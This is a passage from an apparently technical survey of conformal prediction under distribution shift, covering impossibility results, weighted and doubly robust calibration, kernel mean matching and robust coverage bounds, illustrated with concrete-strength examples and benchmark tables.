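The calculation for 90-day concrete applies here too. If the target outcomes can have any relation to the inputs, a guaranteed interval must contain each possible value with probability at least 1 − α, even at inputs that are common in the source data. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a counterpart for classification, where the method returns a set of possible classes and must cover each class separately. The proof uses two target distributions with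 identical inputs. In one, a class also occurs where the classifier scores it poorly, so that class needs a looser threshold. Any method without target labels that covers both distributions must return larger sets than necessary on one of them, even with unlimited target inputs.

### Covariate shift with overlapping inputs

Coverage seems easier to guarantee under covariate shift, because source outcomes help predict target outcomes wherever the inputs overlap. If the engineer also knows the density ratio, which is how much more likely each input is under the target distribution than under the source, she can reweight the calibration data and recover a finite-sample guarantee. Usually she has to estimate the ratio from a sample of inputs, and then she loses that guarantee.

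Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, prove this under the following conditions:

- The data are n independent cases. Each records the input X and whether the case belongs to the source or the target, but the outcome Y is recorded only for source cases.
- Given X, the outcome is independent of whether the case belongs to the source or the target. This is the covariate-shift assumption.
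- X and Y have a joint density, so no exact input value has positive probability.
- The method must cover at least 1 − α of target outcomes, on average over training samples of size n, for every distribution that meets these conditions.

A method that guarantees finite-sample coverage of 1 − α outside the training distribution, using training data alone, must include almost every possible value of the outcome with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the true distribution is. If the outcome can be any real number, the expected length of the method's prediction sets is infinite. Yang and colleagues conclude that a useful finite-sample guarantee requires knowing either the density ratio or the distribution of the outcome given the input in advance.

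Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, prove a similar result for the stronger guarantee that limits the risk of an unlucky training sample. They explicitly require that the data include both populations and that target inputs occur only where source inputs do. If a method guarantees, with 95% confidence over the training data, that it will miss at most 5% of target outcomes, its sets must contain almost every possible value at least 90% of the time, because the two 5% allowances add up to 10%.

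Both theorems assume that coverage must hold for every density ratio, however extreme, so they don't apply when the ratio has a known upper limit. For example, if no input is more than five times as likely under the target as under the source, the engineer can use ordinary 99% intervals, because a 1% miss rate on the source can rise to at most 5% on the target.

### The link to conditional-independence testing

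The proofs turn a prediction method into a statistical test. Covariate shift is a hypothesis of conditional independence, meaning that once we know a specimen's inputs, learning whether it came from the source or the target gives us no more information about its strength. A test of this hypothesis has level α if it rejects with probability at most α whenever the hypothesis is true. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that with continuous inputs, any test that has level α for every distribution satisfying the hypothesis also rejects with probability at most α when the hypothesis is false. Such a test is no better than one that ignores the data and rejects at random with probability α. This is true at every sample size, even if all variables are bounded.

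Qiu and colleagues use this result as follows.

1. Suppose that a method covers at least 1 − α of target outcomes whenever covariate shift holds.
2. Take the training data and one further case whose outcome is known. If the case belongs to the target, reject the hypothesis of covariate shift when the outcome lies outside the prediction set. If it belongs to the source, reject at random with probability α.
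3. Whenever covariate shift holds, this procedure rejects with probability at most α, so it is a valid test.
4. By the theorem of Shah and Peters, it also rejects with probability at most α when covariate shift does not hold. The method must therefore cover at least 1 − α of target outcomes in those worlds too.
5. Consider a world with the same source data and target inputs, but with target outcomes spread evenly over any chosen set of values. The training data contain no target outcomes, so the prediction sets have the same distribution as before. They must cover the chosen values with probability at least 1 − α, and since the choice was free, they must cover almost every value that often.

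A method that is valid under every covariate shift must therefore also be valid under conditional shifts, which only uninformative intervals can achieve.

An informal construction shows why the test fails. Suppose the relation between inputs and outcomes differs between source and target. We can change each input slightly, say from the twelfth decimal place onwards, so that the extra digits encode the specimen's strength. Strength is then the same function of the input in source and target, so covariate shift holds. For any given test, some code of this kind leaves the results almost unchanged, so a test that rejected covariate shift in the original case would also wrongly reject it in the altered one. An engineer who knows the density ratio can rule out the altered case, because there the ratio varies wildly between inputs that differ only from the twelfth decimal place onwards.

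This result matters less in practice than the argument about extrapolation. It is physically possible for concrete to weaken after day 28, but nobody believes that the twelfth decimal of the cement content encodes strength, so an engineer can reasonably assume that the density ratio, or the relation of strength to recipe, varies smoothly. This is still an assumption, and it needs numerical limits before it can give a guarantee for a particular sample size.

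The theorem of Shah and Peters also applies when outcomes are available from both populations. Even then, no test that is valid for all continuous distributions can detect a difference in how the outcome depends on the input. Useful tests need extra assumptions. For example, the test Shah and Peters propose requires two regressions accurate enough that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n.

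The problem does not arise when inputs take only a few values. If age is the only input and all specimens are either 7 or 28 days old, the engineer can compare source and target strengths at each age. She can also calibrate each age separately. Under covariate shift, the resulting intervals keep their coverage for any new mix of the two ages, and she does not need the density ratio.

### Coverage at every single input

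Even without distribution shift, no method can usefully guarantee coverage at every input. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) proved this for inputs with continuous distributions, and *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gave a version with an explicit probability. Suppose a method has coverage of at least 1 − α at almost every input, for every distribution of the data. Then at almost every input that has zero probability of occurring exactly, its prediction set has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α.

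The proof is another two-worlds argument, in which the worlds differ only in a gap between the training points. Suppose a method usually reports intervals no longer than 20 MPa for some range of recipes. Within that range, we can choose a region that contains only one specimen in 100,000. A training set of 1,000 specimens then has a 99% chance of containing none from the region. Suppose the second world differs only inside this region, where strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 100 MPa. The training data are almost always the same in both worlds, so the method still usually reports an interval of at most 20 MPa, which covers no more than 20% of the outcomes in the region. If strength had no upper limit, we could spread the outcomes more widely and bring that coverage as close to zero as we liked.

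Vovk notes two exceptions. If an input, such as a standard recipe always tested at 28 days, recurs with positive probability, the method can base its interval on just the specimens with that exact input. Useful intervals with coverage at every input also exist if the outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus Gaussian noise, but the engineer then has to trust the linear model.

In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber and colleagues study the weaker requirement of 1 − α coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population. Ordinary intervals with marginal coverage of 1 − αδ meet this requirement, because a subgroup cannot have more misses than the whole population. For 95% coverage in every subgroup of at least 10%, the engineer would use 99.5% intervals. Barber and colleagues prove that with continuous inputs no method can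 do essentially better than this. If the noise is Gaussian with the same variance everywhere, 99.5% intervals are 43% wider than 95% intervals. The 99.5% intervals also require at least 199 calibration points instead of 19.

This result also applies to covariate shift. If a subgroup makes up 10% of the source population, the distribution within it is a target distribution with a density ratio of 10 inside the group and 0 outside. A method that covers 95% of outcomes under every shift with a ratio of at most 10 must therefore cover 95% in every such subgroup. If the engineer knows only that the ratio is at most 10, she cannot expect intervals much narrower than the 99.5% intervals.

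She can do better if she needs coverage only for a restricted family of subgroups, such as groups of similar recipes. Barber and colleagues measure how rich the family is by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of points from which the family can pick out every possible subset. If each group contains the recipes within some distance of a central one, the VC dimension is 9 for the concrete data, which have eight inputs. Their method gives intervals of nearly optimal length for the fitted model if the VC dimension is well below δn/(log n)², where n is the number of calibration points. With δ = 10%, that is about 2 for 1,000 points and 75 for 100,000. The theorem leaves a constant unspecified, but a laboratory with 1,000 specimens can take little reassurance from it, since 9 is already above 2.

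Bounds on the regression function f have similar limits. Lei and Wasserman cite earlier proofs that no useful confidence band for the average outcome at each input is valid for all distributions. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) shows that, without assumptions, estimating the median outcome at a given input is as hard as predicting the next outcome. Any method that reports a narrow bound on f, including a Gaussian process, therefore needs a further assumption, such as smoothness.

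### Guarantees that remain possible

The theorems apply to methods that must work for every distribution at a fixed sample size. They don't rule out coverage that approaches 95% for each distribution separately as the sample grows. Lei and Wasserman construct intervals that achieve this at every input under smoothness conditions. Yang and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues achieve it for covariate shift with an estimated density ratio. The sample size needed depends on the unknown distribution, so an engineer with 1,000 specimens cannot tell from an asymptotic theorem alone whether her intervals' coverage is close to 95%.

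Finite-sample guarantees are possible if an assumption excludes the cases in which the intervals would fail. To check a claimed guarantee, a reviewer can describe a case that would produce the same data but in which the true value falls outside the reported interval, then ask which stated assumption rules it out. For 90-day concrete strength, that assumption might be a limit on how fast strength can fall after day 28. If no assumption excludes such a case and the intervals are still narrow, the claimed guarantee is false.

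Measured outcomes from the target population can replace such an assumption. If the engineer crushes 19 randomly chosen 90-day specimens and uses them as the calibration set, split conformal prediction again guarantees 95% marginal coverage for further specimens from the same population, however badly the model extrapolates. Other methods update their intervals as outcomes arrive during operation. These methods are consistent with the theorem of Shah and Peters because marginal coverage is a single probability, which the engineer can estimate by counting misses without testing whether two populations have the same relation of outcome to input at every input.

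Han and colleagues calculate how many target labels are needed, though only for classification. With K classes, estimating every class's threshold to within ε takes on the order of (log K)/ε² labels per class, so halving the error requires four times as many labels. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in general if it fixes the number of labels for each class in advance. For ten classes, 95% coverage of each and 95% confidence that all ten thresholds are valid, their procedure needs at least 117 labels per class to return any finite threshold. A regression model with a single marginal coverage target has only one threshold to estimate. The rate is similar there, because under the Beta distribution for split conformal prediction, halving the standard deviation of coverage takes about four times as many calibration points.

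## When does reweighting the calibration data restore coverage?

New outcomes from the target population restore the guarantee, but they can take weeks to collect. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) describes how to correct the old calibration set for covariate shift without them. The method, weighted conformal prediction, gives more weight to calibration points whose inputs are common in the target population.

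### The weighted quantile

Let w(x) be the density ratio (target over source) at input x. For a new input x, calibration point i and the new point receive the normalized weights

pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / (Σⱼ w(Xⱼ) + w(x)) and p_new = w(x) / (Σⱼ w(Xⱼ) + w(x)).

The rest of the procedure resembles split conformal prediction, with weights in place of counts:

1. Sort the calibration residuals from smallest to largest.
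2. Starting from the smallest, add up their weights until the total reaches 1 − α.
3. Take the residual at which this happens as q, and report the prediction plus or minus q.
4. If all the calibration weights together fall short of 1 − α, report an infinite interval.

The new point's outcome is unknown, so the method treats its residual as infinite. If all weights are equal, their running total reaches 1 − α at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, which is the same position the unweighted method uses.

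Tibshirani and colleagues prove that under covariate shift these intervals cover at least 1 − α of target outcomes on average, for any model and any sample size, if two conditions hold. The engineer must know the density ratio up to a constant factor, which cancels in the weights. Target inputs must also occur only where source inputs can, since otherwise the ratio is infinite.

The proof extends the rank argument. Suppose we know the n + 1 specimens but not which of them is the new one. If specimen i is the new one, the joint density is the target density of specimen i times the source densities of the others. Under covariate shift, this equals the product of all n + 1 source densities, times w(xᵢ). Only w(xᵢ) depends on i, so specimen i is the new one with probability proportional to w(xᵢ). The new residual is therefore a random draw from the n + 1 residuals with those probabilities, and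 it lies at or below their weighted quantile with probability at least 1 − α. Treating the new residual as infinite can only raise that quantile.

Without further conditions, reweighting gives no useful upper bound on coverage. A single calibration point can have a large share of the weight, so coverage can exceed 1 − α by much more than 1/(n + 1), the limit for the unweighted method.

### A worked example

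Suppose the calibration set has 50 specimens aged 7 days and 50 aged 28 days, and that 90% of the plant's requests are now for 28 days. The density ratio is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the 7-day specimens and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the 28-day specimens, so the calibration weights sum to 100. Suppose also that the five largest residuals are 11.8, 10.4, 9.1, 8.6 and 8.0 MPa, and that all but the 8.6 MPa residual come from 28-day specimens.

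Unweighted split conformal prediction at 95% uses the 96th smallest residual, 8.0 MPa, as its cutoff. In the weighted version, a new 28-day specimen brings the total weight to 101.8, and the residuals up to the cutoff q must have at least 95% of that, or 96.7. The new specimen accounts for 1.8 of the remaining 5.1, which leaves at most 3.3 for the residuals above q. The largest residual has weight 1.8 and the two largest together have 3.6, so q is the second largest residual, 10.4 MPa.

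The same calculation gives 9.1 MPa for a new 7-day specimen. Coverage is still marginal, and this interval is narrower only because the new specimen has a smaller weight, not because young concrete is easier to predict.

The 95% interval also becomes infinite if the calibration points make up less than 95% of the total weight. With 100 calibration points of weight 1, their share is 100/(100 + w(x)), which falls below 95% once w(x) exceeds 100 × 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3. With 19 calibration points the limit is 1, which agrees with 19 being the minimum sample size for ordinary 95% intervals.

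### Effective sample size

Unequal weights leave the engineer with less information than the number of calibration points suggests. A common measure is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σᵢ w(Xᵢ))² / Σᵢ w(Xᵢ)².

The effective sample size equals n if all weights are equal and 1 if a single point has all the weight. In the worked example it is 100²/(50 × 0.2² + 50 × 1.8²), or about 61.

If the calibration set had contained only five 28-day specimens and 95 younger ones, the older ones would each have a weight of 18 and the effective sample size would be about 6. A new 28-day specimen would have 18/118, or 15%, of the total weight, so its interval would be infinite. The engineer would get no usable interval for 90% of her requests. Five specimens could not support a 95% interval by themselves either. To get finite intervals with the same proportions, she would need about 340 calibration specimens,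 about 17 of them 28 days old.

### Estimating the density ratio

Engineers rarely know the density ratio, but they can estimate it from inputs alone. The engineer labels source inputs 0 and target inputs 1, then trains a classifier to estimate p̂(x), the probability that an input x came from the target. By Bayes' rule, the true odds equal the density ratio times a constant, so she can use

ŵ(x) = p̂(x)/(1 − p̂(x)).

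These odds are very sensitive to errors in p̂ when p̂ is close to 1. A probability of 0.98 gives a weight of 49 and a probability of 0.99 gives 99, so an error of one percentage point roughly doubles the weight.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 noise measurements from NASA airfoils, with five inputs and a nominal coverage of 90%. They resampled the test data with known probabilities to create a covariate shift, so they knew the exact ratio. Across 5,000 random splits, unweighted intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted outcomes on average, and exact weights raised this to 90.8%. Weights estimated by logistic regression and by random forests each gave 91.0%.

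The coverage of weighted intervals varied more between splits than that of unweighted intervals without a shift. The weights' smaller effective sample size explains the difference, because the coverage of unweighted intervals calibrated on that many points varied by almost the same amount.

The experiment was favourable to estimated weights because it had few inputs and the logarithm of the true ratio was linear in them, as logistic regression assumes. The random forests sometimes returned a probability of exactly 1, which gives an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues restricted the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Even then, some intervals from the random forests were much longer than those from logistic regression.

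Lei and Candès, as reported by Pournaderi, showed that when the weights are estimated, coverage falls below 1 − α by at most half the average of |ŵ(X) − w(X)| over source inputs. Suppose the engineer in the worked example estimates that 80% of requests are for 28 days, when the true share is 90%. Her weights are 0.4 and 1.6 instead of 0.2 and 1.8, so coverage could fall up to 10 percentage points below 1 − α. If misses are four times as common at 28 days as at 7, the actual shortfall is only about 0.4 points. The bound is larger because it also covers much worse cases. She cannot calculate it, because it depends on the true ratio, but she can check whether the weighted calibration inputs resemble the target inputs, for example in average age and cement content.

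Sometimes a simpler variable explains the whole shift. If customers order more high-strength concrete but the recipes within each product type have not changed, the density ratio depends only on the type. The engineer can then estimate it from the old and new shares of each type, without comparing distributions over eight inputs. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest this approach for cases with many inputs, but the engineer has to justify the claim that only the shares changed.

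### Weighted intervals on engineering data

Lawal and colleagues tested weighted conformalized quantile regression in their benchmark. They estimated the density ratio by logistic regression on the inputs, their squares and their products. In this table, coverage counts only the points for which the method returned a finite interval:

| Dataset | ESS, soft shift | Abstention | Coverage | ESS, hard shift | Abstention | Coverage |
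|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 38 | 26% | 95% | 60 | 97% | 67% |
| Energy | 12 | 54% | 94% | 47 | 100% | – |
| Power plant | 172 | 0% | 97% | 46 | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht | 7 | 76% | 90% | 10 | 100% | – |
| Naval | 130 | 0% | 94% | 86 | 100% | – |
| Turbofan | 203 | 1% | 96% | 367 | 37% | 97% |
| Air quality | 125 | 0% | 97% | 33 | 68% | 95% |

Under soft shift, the method almost never abstained on the four datasets with an effective sample size above 120, but it abstained often on the other three. Small calibration sets caused abstentions even without a shift. On the yacht data, with an effective sample size of 19, the method abstained on 31% of points from the source distribution.

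Better density-ratio estimates would not have reduced abstention, but more calibration data in the right places would have. Lawal and colleagues checked the effect of estimation error on the six datasets where they had set the soft shift themselves and so knew the exact ratio. The method abstained on 28% of points with exact weights and 26% with estimated weights, and coverage was about the same. Most of the difference came from the concrete data, where the exact weights were less equal and gave an effective sample size of 28 instead of 38.

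Reweighting seemed to improve coverage under soft shift. On the same six datasets, ordinary conformalized quantile regression covered 91% of outcomes on average and 83% in the worst subgroup, compared with 95% and 92% for the weighted version. The comparison somewhat favors the weighted version, because its figures exclude the points where it abstained.

Those points instead count as covered under the theorem, since an infinite interval always contains the outcome. If the method abstains on a share a of points, 95% coverage overall guarantees only (0.95 − a)/(1 − a) coverage on the rest. This bound is 93% at the abstention rate for concrete under soft shift and 79% at the rate for yachts. If the method abstains on 95% of points or more, the theorem guarantees no coverage for the finite intervals.

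Under hard shift, the method abstained, by returning an infinite interval, on an average of 98% of points in the five extrapolation datasets and 85% across all seven datasets. Abstaining is the right response to extrapolation, but the remaining finite intervals can still mislead. On the concrete data, coverage was 99% when infinite intervals were counted as hits, but only 67% among the finite intervals, which the method gave for about eight specimens per run. The 67% figure is imprecise because it comes from only about 40 predictions over five runs, but it is clearly far below 95%.

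Effective sample size alone would not have predicted these abstentions. For concrete, it was 60 under hard shift and 38 under soft shift, yet the method abstained almost four times as often under hard shift. The formula for effective sample size uses only the calibration weights, while abstention also depends on the weight of the new point, which the classifier makes very large for old concrete. An engineer therefore needs to check both the effective sample size and the new point's weight.

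Coverage on the answered points stayed at 95% or above for the turbofan and air-quality data, but the theorem does not explain this, because both datasets have a conditional shift. The method would have returned the same intervals even if the relation between input and outcome had changed much more.

### Doubly robust calibration

Yang and colleagues reduce the dependence on the density ratio by adding a model of the scores. This model, m̂(q, x), estimates the probability that the score at input x is at most q, and the engineer fits it to source outcomes. With n_S source points, n_T target inputs and scores Rᵢ, her estimate of target coverage at threshold q is

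(1/n_T) Σ_target m̂(q, Xⱼ) + (1/n_S) Σ_source ŵ(Xᵢ) [1{Rᵢ ≤ q} − m̂(q, Xᵢ)],

where 1{Rᵢ ≤ q} is 1 if the score is at most q and 0 otherwise, and ŵ has an average of 1 over the source. She uses the smallest q for which this estimate reaches 1 − α.

If m̂ is correct, the terms in square brackets average to zero, so errors in the weights do not bias the estimate. If the weights are correct, the errors of m̂ cancel between the two sums. Statisticians call such an estimate doubly robust because only m̂ or the weights, not both, must be correct. If both are slightly wrong, the resulting error in coverage is at most proportional to the product of their errors, so halving both errors cuts this bound to a quarter.

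The guarantee is asymptotic and requires at least one of the two estimates to converge to the truth. The method uses one threshold for all inputs and does not abstain on unusual ones, so the engineer also loses a useful warning. A conditional shift invalidates both estimates, because the score model is fitted to source outcomes.

Qiu and colleagues use similar estimates in PredSet-1Step, a method that limits the risk of an unlucky training sample. It calculates an upper confidence limit on the target miss rate for each candidate threshold, then chooses the threshold that gives the narrowest intervals with an acceptable limit. The stated confidence is only approximate, with an error typically of order n^(1/4) times the square root of the product of the two estimation errors. If both estimation errors shrink like n^(−1/2), halving the error in confidence takes 16 times as much data. If they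 shrink only like n^(−1/4), the error in confidence need not shrink at all. Yang and colleagues' method does not need the estimation errors to shrink faster than this, but its high-confidence guarantee allows a small error in the coverage level itself.

### Kernel mean matching

Another repair chooses the weights directly, without a classifier. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, use kernel mean matching, which looks for weights that make the calibration inputs resemble the target inputs on average. A kernel defines a set of features φ(x) for each input, and the method minimizes

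‖(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢφ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ φ(zⱼ)‖²

over the weights wᵢ, where the xᵢ are calibration inputs and the zⱼ are m target inputs. Every weight must lie between 0 and a fixed maximum, which prevents a few points from dominating.

Laghuvarapu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, coverage differs from 1 − α by at most

c × mismatch + 2ε + (5 + √(½ log(1/δ))) / √ESS.

The mismatch is the remaining distance between the weighted calibration inputs and the target distribution, measured with the kernel. The constants c and ε depend on how the score distribution varies with the input, which the engineer does not know. The last term is large at realistic sample sizes. For δ = 0.05 and an effective sample size of 1,000, it is about 20 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points takes an effective sample size of about 15,500. The bound is more useful as a guide to choosing weights,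 which should match the target distribution closely and be fairly equal, than as a guarantee for a particular model.

If some target inputs have no similar calibration points, no bounded weights can produce a good match. A selective version therefore also chooses which target inputs to keep, subject to a minimum share, and returns predictions only for those. Laghuvarapu and colleagues set the share at 50% and tested both versions on five datasets of molecules, using the 15% of molecules furthest from the centre of each dataset as the target. The table shows the average gap between actual and nominal coverage, in percentage points, over nominal levels from 50% to 90%:

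| Dataset | No weights | Logistic classifier | Kernel matching | Selective version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES (mutagenicity) | 16.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Tox21 (toxicity) | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| BBB-Martins (entry into the brain) | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| hERG (cardiac toxicity) | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| HIV (inhibition of the virus) | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

On the HIV data, coverage was worse with the classifier weights than with no weights. The classifier used 64 features per molecule, compared with five inputs for the airfoil data. Kernel matching gave better coverage than the unweighted intervals in every case, but it left a coverage gap of 32 points on the BBB-Martins data.

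The selective version had the smallest gaps, but its results include only the molecules it kept, which were half of the total. Some of its advantage may come from dropping difficult molecules that the other methods still had to predict. All five tasks are classification problems, so the results are only indirect evidence about intervals for engineering quantities.

### Coverage for one calibration set

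Weighted conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over calibration sets, and unequal weights usually make the coverage from any one set less predictable. Pournaderi derives limits on coverage for the particular set an engineer has. In the paper's main example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the source population and about 1% of the target, so the density ratio is about 21 in the subgroup and 0.99 elsewhere.

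Some earlier bounds divide the number of calibration points by the largest ratio, so 1,000 points count as only 48. Pournaderi proves that the divisor can instead be the average ratio over the 5% of target cases where it is highest. That average is 5.2, so 1,000 points count as about 190. The usual formula for effective sample size gives a higher figure, about 830 per 1,000 in large samples, but it doesn't account for the possibility that most of the outcomes the intervals miss have large weights, which makes the threshold less stable.

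To be 95% confident of at least 95% coverage, the engineer computes the weighted quantile at a level higher than 95%. If the ratio never exceeds 4, one of Pournaderi's simpler bounds requires about 1,100 calibration points to give a finite interval. Without a shift, 59 points suffice, but this bound would still require about 270, so part of the increase comes from the bound itself.

Rejection sampling, which Pournaderi attributes to Park and colleagues, can need fewer points. It keeps each calibration point with probability w(x) divided by the largest ratio. The kept points are a random sample from the target distribution, so ordinary calibration works on them. If the largest ratio is 4, it keeps a quarter of the points on average, so about 240 would be enough to leave 59. In the subgroup example, however, it would discard 95% of the data. The selection is also random, so two engineers with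 the same data can report different intervals.

Both methods need a known upper limit on the density ratio. The largest ratio in a sample is not such a limit, because a rarer input may have a higher one.

### Covering a class of shifts

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, avoid estimating a density ratio by guaranteeing coverage under every ratio in a class that the engineer chooses in advance. She picks d features of the input, such as a constant, the age and the cement content. The class is all weighted sums of these features that are never negative.

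For a new input, the method considers each possible outcome in turn. It computes the outcome's score, adds it to the calibration scores, and fits a quantile regression of score on the chosen features at level 1 − α. The prediction set includes the outcome if its score is no higher than the fitted quantile at the new input. The regression balances misses against non-misses when the points are weighted by each feature, so its miss rate is close to α under any reweighting in the class. Since the fit treats all n + 1 points alike, this also holds for the new point on average. The guarantee holds in finite samples and requires no target inputs.

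With only a constant feature, the method reduces to split conformal prediction. With one feature for each age group, it is close to calibrating each group separately. With d features and continuous scores, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most d/(n + 1) times the expected largest value of the ratio among the points. For nine features, 1,000 calibration points and a ratio of up to 5, the excess is at most about 4.5 percentage points. Adding features protects against more shifts but can widen the intervals.

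The engineer still has to argue that the real density ratio belongs to her class. Once target inputs arrive, she can partly check this by comparing their distribution with that of the reweighted source inputs. This comparison cannot reveal a conditional shift, such as the altered cement.

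## What can be guaranteed when only the size of the shift is known?

Reweighting requires knowledge of how the inputs changed, and it fails if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed too. Sometimes the engineer can justify only a limit, called the radius, on the distance between the source and target distributions, and doesn't know the direction of the shift. Distributionally robust conformal prediction uses the radius to choose a threshold large enough to maintain coverage for every target distribution within it. The distance usually compares inputs and outcomes together, so the guarantee also holds under conditional shifts, such as the altered cement, if they stay within the radius.

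### Two simple limits

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. An outcome missing its interval is one such event, so if the distance is at most 0.03, the miss rate on the target can exceed the miss rate on the source by at most three percentage points. The engineer can therefore use the 98% quantile of the source residuals, which gives a miss rate of 2% on the source and at most 5% on the target. A finite 98% quantile requires at least 49 calibration points.

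At a distance of 0.05, the shift alone can cause the full 5% of misses allowed. The source miss rate would then have to be zero, and no number of calibration residuals is enough to establish that for a finite threshold. Beyond 0.05, for any finite interval, some permitted target distribution puts more than 5% of outcomes outside it.

Another way to limit the shift is to bound the ratio of the joint density of input and outcome under the target to that under the source. For 95% coverage under the target, a ratio of at most 5 requires a source miss rate of 1%, and so at least 99 calibration points, as with the earlier limit on the inputs alone. The table shows what several limits require for the same coverage, with interval widths calculated for Gaussian errors centred on zero.

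| Assumed limit | Source quantile | Minimum calibration points | Width relative to ordinary 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 95% | 19 | 1.00 |
| Total variation 0.03 | 98% | 49 | 1.19 |
| Total variation 0.04 | 99% | 99 | 1.31 |
| Total variation 0.05 | 100% | No number is enough | Infinite |
| Density ratio 2 | 97.5% | 39 | 1.14 |
| Density ratio 5 | 99% | 99 | 1.31 |
| Density ratio 50 | 99.9% | 999 | 1.68 |

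The total variation guarantee gives finite 95% intervals only when the distance is below 0.05. Shifts that small do little damage, since ordinary 95% intervals still cover more than 90% of target outcomes. In the benchmark of Lawal and colleagues, the average coverage of split conformal prediction fell from 96% to 48% under hard shift. The distance is always at least as large as the drop in coverage, so it must have averaged at least about 0.48, roughly ten times the limit for finite 95% intervals.

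A limit on the density ratio allows a larger loss of coverage, since a limit of 5 could let the coverage of ordinary 95% intervals fall to 75%. But it rules out extrapolation, where the ratio is infinite. A limit on total variation allows a little extrapolation. If 3% of a plant's requests concern 90-day concrete and nothing else has changed, the distance is 0.03, and 98% intervals keep 95% coverage overall even if they miss every 90-day strength. The overall guarantee is therefore of little use to someone who builds with 90-day concrete.

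### Other distances between distributions

*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) solves the same problem for f-divergences, a family of distances between distributions. An f-divergence is the average of f(density ratio) over the source, where f is convex and f(1) = 0. For example, f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared deviation of the ratio from 1.

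They prove that the worst case depends on the source only through its coverage at the chosen threshold, β. To reduce coverage from β to z with the least divergence, a target distribution makes all hits rarer by one common factor and all misses more frequent by another. The divergence is then

β f(z/β) + (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β)).

Suppose prediction intervals have coverage β before the shift, and the shifted distribution is within divergence ρ of the original. The worst-case coverage after the shift is the smallest z for which the divergence between Bernoulli distributions with means z and β is at most ρ. For the chi-squared divergence, it is β − √(ρβ(1 − β)), or zero if that is negative. With ρ = 0.01, guaranteeing 95% coverage after the shift requires β = 96.8%.

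The choice of distance can matter as much as the radius. In the plant example, the share of requests for 28-day strength rises from 50% to 90%, and the rest are for 7 days. The density ratio is at most 1.8, so 97.2% intervals are enough. The chi-squared divergence is 0.64, which requires 99.7% intervals and nearly 300 calibration points. The total variation distance is 0.4, and at that radius no finite interval can guarantee the required coverage. These results differ for the same shift because each radius also allows other target distributions. For any finite interval, a total variation radius of 0.4 allows a distribution that puts 40% of outcomes outside it.

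Cauchois and colleagues tested the method on nine regression datasets, using random forests and a nominal coverage of 95%. They reweighted the test data towards one end of the direction in which the inputs varied most, and fixed the chi-squared radius at 0.01, about the median divergence that this produced. On five datasets, the method raised average coverage above 95% where ordinary conformal intervals had fallen short. One of these was the airfoil dataset, which had a divergence of 3.65. The worst-case formula would allow coverage below 65% at that divergence, so the actual shift was evidently far from the worst one of its size. On the banking data and two housing datasets, where the divergence also exceeded the radius, the correction was not enough to reach 95%.

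### Fixed weights for drifting data

With a single radius, all calibration points count equally, but if a process drifts, last week's specimens resemble the next one more than last year's do. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) let the engineer give each calibration point a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 that reflects how much she trusts it. She then takes a weighted quantile of the residuals, with weight 1 for the new point. She must fix the weights without looking at the data, so they are not estimates of a density ratio.

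Let w̃ᵢ be wᵢ divided by the sum of all the weights, including the new point's. Let R be the list of all n + 1 residuals, and Rⁱ the list after calibration point i and the new point swap places. Barber and colleagues prove that coverage is at least

1 − α − Σᵢ w̃ᵢ d(R, Rⁱ),

where d is the total variation distance. The theorem makes no assumption about the joint distribution of the data. If the data happen to be exchangeable, every distance is zero and any fixed weights give full coverage.

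The proof compares the original list with the swapped ones:

1. In any list of residuals, the positions whose residuals exceed the weighted quantile hold at most α of the total weight.
2. Pick a position at random, with probabilities equal to the normalized weights, and swap the new point into it. If the new outcome missed its interval, its residual also exceeds the weighted quantile of the swapped list. This step requires the new point to have at least as much weight as any other, a condition that Angelopoulos and colleagues state explicitly.
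3. If swaps did not change the distribution of the list, step 1 would limit the probability of a miss to α. A swap with point i can raise the probability for that position by at most d(R, Rⁱ), and averaging over positions gives the bound.

For independent data, d(R, Rⁱ) is at most twice the distance between the distributions of point i and the new point, because swapping the two points changes two positions. If all calibration points come from one source at a distance of 0.03, the theorem guarantees only about 89% coverage from ordinary 95% intervals, while the direct argument guarantees 92%. The theorem is more useful when some calibration points are closer to the target than others.

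Suppose that a specimen tested j places before the new one differs from it in distribution by at most 0.0001 × j. With 1,000 equally weighted points, the loss of coverage is at most 10 percentage points. If the weights are instead multiplied by 0.99 for each step into the past, the loss is at most 2 points, but the effective sample size falls from 1,000 to about 200. A factor of 0.95 or less is too small, because the weights then add up to less than 19 and every 95% interval is infinite.

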